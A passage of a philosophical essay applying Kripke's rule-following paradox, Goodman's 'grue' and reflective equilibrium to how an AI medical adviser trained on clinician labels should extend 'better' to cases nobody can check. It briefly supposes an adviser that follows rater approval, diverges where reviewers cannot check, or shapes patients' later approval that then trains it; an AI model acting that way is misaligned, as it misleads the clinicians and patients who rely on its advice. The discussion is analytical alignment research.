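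The person's past answers fit both functions, so the most serious candidate for what determines which one they meant is their dispositions. If we asked them for 68 + 57, they would say "125". Kripke replied that dispositions are limited too, because people die before they can add very large numbers. He defined another function, which the encyclopedia calls skaddition. It matches addition for numbers small enough that we are disposed to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. A person's dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition. Function G has the same structure, since it differs from B exactly where people can no longer check.

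Mistakes are another problem for this answer. If someone regularly says that 6 + 5 is 10 and 6 + 6 is 11, we would like to say that they mean addition and make mistakes. But if they mean whatever function their answers follow, they are correctly computing a different one. Similarly, if "better" means whatever clinicians are disposed to call better, function A is the intended function by definition, and clinicians can't be mistaken when they choose the familiar-looking plan for the patient with the rare disease. Kripke's deepest objection was that dispositions only describe what people will say and don't determine what they ought to say, as a meaning does.

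We could ask instead what the person would say under ideal conditions, with a bigger brain and a much longer life. Kripke answered that nobody knows, since such a person might go insane or start following a quus-like rule. Stipulating that they would carry out their intentions for "plus" assumes there is a fact about what they meant, which is what the sceptic questions. Simplicity doesn't help either, because it can guide a choice between hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic denies that there is one. Another reply is that meaning addition is a basic mental state that needs no further explanation. Kripke admitted that this reply may be irrefutable but called it desperate, because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many sums.

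### Meaning and prediction

Goodman asked why we should predict that grass will stay green rather than grue. *On Kripke’s and Goodman’s Uses of ‘Grue’* (Hacking, 1993) quotes Kripke's account of how his question differs from Goodman's. Kripke asks how we know that we didn't mean grue by "green" in the past, in which case we should now call the sky "green".

The company faces both questions. Suppose clinicians have labelled thousands of replies "harmful" or "harmless", and a patient asks about a drug that removes grief after a death. Goodman's question is how the adviser will classify the drug, which the company could find out by running the adviser. But the company still wouldn't know whether the classification was right, because that depends on whether "harmful", as the clinicians used it, covers the loss of grief.

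Dorst argues that Goodman's own solution leads back to Kripke's paradox. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, so Goodman's solution works only if people who said "green" were talking about green things. If they might have meant grue, the class of grue things might have the long record of use.

### Agreement with other people

Kripke thought it "insane and intolerable" to conclude that nobody means anything by any word. On his reading, Wittgenstein stops looking for a fact that makes it true that someone means addition, and looks instead at when people are justified in saying so. They are justified if the person's answers agree with the community's in enough cases. Someone who had always lived alone would have nobody to correct them, so whatever seemed right to them would be right.

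The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too, so its members could all be following skaddition, and whatever seems right to the whole community would count as right. Wright (1984) also holds that a community ultimately does no better than a solitary speaker on the question of objective meaning. If agreement were the standard for the adviser, the familiar-looking plan would count as correct if clinicians agreed on it, and there would be no verdict if they had no settled reaction.

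Communities do keep correcting their members, though. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, contrast this with the testing of a language model, which uses only a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. In their experiments, some models added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but failed abruptly on longer numbers. Six known remedies often moved the point of failure but did not remove it. The models may have been unable to carry out the right rule, rather than following a different one. Either way, Barman and colleagues could mark the answers wrong because the definition of addition covers numbers of any length.

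Anyone who has learned to add in columns can apply the method to longer numbers, but clinicians share no definition or procedure that picks the better of any two treatments. So even if Kripke's sceptic is wrong about "plus", the meaning of "better" may leave some comparisons undecided.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, the facts can determine how to extend "better" to cases no one can judge, much as the chemistry of gold determines whether a metal at the centre of a planet is gold.

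The best argument for realism is that it makes sense of how people think about hard cases. Relatives who wonder whether a personality-changing drug would be good for a patient usually feel that they are trying to find something out, and that they could get it wrong even if everyone agreed with them. Societies have approved of slavery, and most people now believe those societies were mistaken, not that they correctly applied a different standard.

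They also have to explain how people's words and judgments connect with the moral facts. Eligible meanings are one proposed explanation for the words. Critics question the connection for judgments, pointing out that evolution shaped many of our values and would have done so whether or not they were true. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments imply for AI.

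Even if realism is true and a correct function exists, the company gains no additional labels, and A and G still fit every verified judgment. The correct function might also differ from anything the clinicians meant. Suppose doctors morally ought to let some patients die to spare laboratory animals, but no clinician would accept this, however long they thought about it. An adviser that followed the moral truth would depart from the intended extension, and the company would have to decide which of the two it wanted.

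### If reflection settles the answer

A second group of philosophers ties value to people's own attitudes, corrected for ignorance and confusion. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the term "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value.

This view works well for the rare disease case. Clinicians choose the familiar-looking plan because they can't see what the other would do. If they knew how both plans would turn out, they would choose the one that does more good, so their actual choice is a mistake by their own standard. The view therefore gives a reason to prefer B to A without needing moral facts that are independent of people. It also fits how people deliberate, since they often ask what they would think if they understood a situation better.

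We have to say what the idealised clinician is like, and Kripke's objection to ideal conditions applies here too. If we describe the clinician in neutral terms, as someone who knows every medical fact and has a thousand years to think, we don't know what they would conclude or whether we should trust it. If we say that they reflect *well*, we are using a value word to explain value.

The order of reflection may also matter. Suppose a clinician finds each of these claims convincing:

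- A certain treatment, which slowly changes a patient's personality over ten years, is good for the patient.
- A drug that made the same change overnight would not be good for the patient.
- The speed of a change makes no difference to whether it is good for the patient.

Any two of the claims are consistent, but the three together are not. A clinician who considers them one at a time, and accepts each unless it conflicts with those already accepted, will reject whichever comes last. Of the six possible orders, two lead the clinician to approve the overnight drug, two to reject the slow treatment, and two to conclude that speed matters. Real people go back and reconsider, so the example exaggerates the problem. But they must still give up at least one claim, and a claim they have reasoned from for years is usually harder to drop than a new one.

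Nobody has shown that every careful way of reflecting would lead to the same conclusions. If it did, none of this would matter. Carlsmith, who had treated idealizing subjectivism as a best guess, concluded that without strong empirical assumptions it can't provide the privileged standard some people hope for. Carlsmith thinks people can't forever aim to approximate an ideal self, and sometimes have to decide who to become.

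### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

The best-known account of such reflection is in Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, where he also presented the new riddle. In a passage Dorst quotes, Goodman says that people amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it violates a rule they are unwilling to amend. He thought the resulting agreement between rules and inferences was the only justification either needs. John Rawls applied the method to ethics and named it *reflective equilibrium*.

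Refining a rule depends at each step on a verdict about some case. A clinician might start with the rule "choose the treatment that adds the most years of life". This rule ranks two years of agony above one good year, so the clinician amends it to give years in poor health less weight. The amended rule then implies that saving a disabled person's life does less good than saving someone else's. The clinician may amend the rule again or decide that the objection was confused.

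We often lack trustworthy verdicts on uncheckable cases, so we have to rely mostly on rules there, and they give some guidance. "Recommend whatever raters would approve of" fits all the company's verified judgments, but few clinicians would accept it as a rule, since they care about approval only as a sign that the advice is good. They would also reject a rule that reversed the verdict whenever reviewers couldn't follow a treatment. Reflective equilibrium can therefore exclude both A and G, because it counts people's judgments about general rules as evidence, and those judgments cover cases no one can check.

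Goodman's method does less well when people find two rules equally attractive. Suppose one rule judges a treatment by what the patient wanted beforehand, and the other by what the patient will want afterwards. The rules give the same verdict whenever treatment leaves the patient's wants unchanged, as setting a broken leg normally does, but they can give different verdicts on a drug that changes the patient's personality. Clinicians can imagine such a drug and consult their reactions to it, which is why philosophers rely heavily on invented cases. But those reactions may be divided, and clinicians would have no reactions to a plan too intricate to describe. If both rules remain consistent with people's judgments, Goodman's method justifies both.

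The method can also overturn judgments that seemed settled. According to *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, the method's proponents deny that it is particularly conservative and think it can accommodate large revisions. Someone who has always thought eating meat acceptable may reflect and decide that it is wrong. The company has been treating verified judgments as fixed points that the right function must pass through. But if clinicians would, on reflection, reject some of the standards behind those judgments, the function they would then endorse would not fit all the labels, and training would penalize it for the mismatch.

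### If several extensions are equally faithful

The last possibility is that nothing determines a single extension. Armstrong bases the 2026 research programme on the claim that our values are formally underdefined, meaning that we have no definition of them that works in all possible futures. "Prevent human suffering" is clear enough in a hospital but unclear when applied to an imperfect computer copy of a human mind. Armstrong adds that an AI with unlimited observations and computing power could answer every empirical question but would still face moral choices that observation doesn't settle.

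Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, give the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who is also a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia existed, such a person could be loyal to Croatia and to Yugoslavia at once. When Croatia declared independence in 1991, the person had to choose between them. Both loyalties might have been strong, and perhaps nothing in the person's mind in 1985 determined which they would choose.

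This view explains why well-informed people can still disagree when they agree on every medical fact, and why extending a concept sometimes feels like a decision. It doesn't imply that every extension is acceptable. There is no exact height at which a man becomes tall, but a two-metre man is tall by every reasonable cut-off. In the same way, we can treat a value judgment as settled if it is the same under every acceptable extension. The weakness of this view is that someone has to say why G is unacceptable, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable extensions will itself be unclear.

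A realist can object that people also disagreed about the cause of cholera, though a right answer existed all along, so persistent disagreement is weak evidence of indeterminacy. A company that believed in indeterminacy might also stop looking for an answer too soon, and treat a choice between two plans as having no right answer when one of them would cause more pain.

Carlsmith says in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that often little is at stake when a concept doesn't settle a case. If there is no answer about whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, someone who values life has less reason to care about the pattern. Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. People care a great deal about not being manipulated, but have only a rough idea of where persuasion becomes manipulation, and a very capable AI will constantly face choices that fall in between. It often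 couldn't ask people what to do, because they might not understand the situation, there might be no time, or the AI might foresee that rewording the question would reverse their answer.

### What the company would have to build

The three views often agree about what the adviser should do:

| Question | Moral realism | Idealised judgment | Indeterminacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which plan causes less pain over thirty years? | One answer | One answer | One answer |
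| Should the adviser reverse its verdict because reviewers can't follow a treatment? | No | No | No |
| Is the overnight personality-changing drug good for the patient? | One answer, perhaps unknowable | One answer if reflection converges | Possibly either |

Doubting that there is a single intended extension is therefore no reason to stop worrying about A and G, but it does change what counts as success in cases like the third row.

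If realists are right, the company has to find one function, and even a perfect prediction of what clinicians would think could miss it.

If idealised judgment determines the intended extension, the adviser has to simulate reflection. June Ku has worked on how an AI could identify a person's higher-order utility functions, roughly their preferences about their own preferences, and suspects these amount to some form of reflective equilibrium. But a simulation of reflection also has to extend beyond what people have checked. Clinicians have reflected for hours or years, never for centuries, and every piece of reflection anyone has observed may fit both "what they would conclude from good arguments" and "what they would conclude from persuasive ones". Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable of reasoning in ways people would endorse, and thinks getting them to do it is the harder problem.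 Ethics also provides no later observation that would show whether a conclusion was right. Researchers can see opinions converge, but that doesn't show the conclusion is right, because people can converge on a mistake.

If several extensions are equally faithful, any one of them would satisfy the company. Twenty uncheckable yes-or-no cases allow 1,048,576 extensions. If eight of the cases are open, meaning that either answer is acceptable, then 256 extensions are acceptable instead of one. That is still only one in 4,096, because the adviser has to get the other twelve cases right. It also has to recognise which eight are open, so that it can leave those choices to the people they affect.

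*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no fixed statement of values is enough for robust alignment, and that a specification should stay responsive to what it governs. Leaving choices open fits this argument. For the company, that would mean letting patients and clinicians decide open questions as they arise, and updating the adviser to reflect their decisions.

But the adviser could influence those decisions. Suppose it recommends the personality-changing drug to 100 patients, and afterwards 95 of them are glad they took it. This is strong evidence that the advice was good if the rule is to judge it by what patients want after treatment, but hardly any evidence if the rule is to judge it by what they wanted beforehand, since the drug may have produced the approval. If the company used those 95 reports to update the adviser, it would be choosing the first rule, perhaps without anyone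 noticing.
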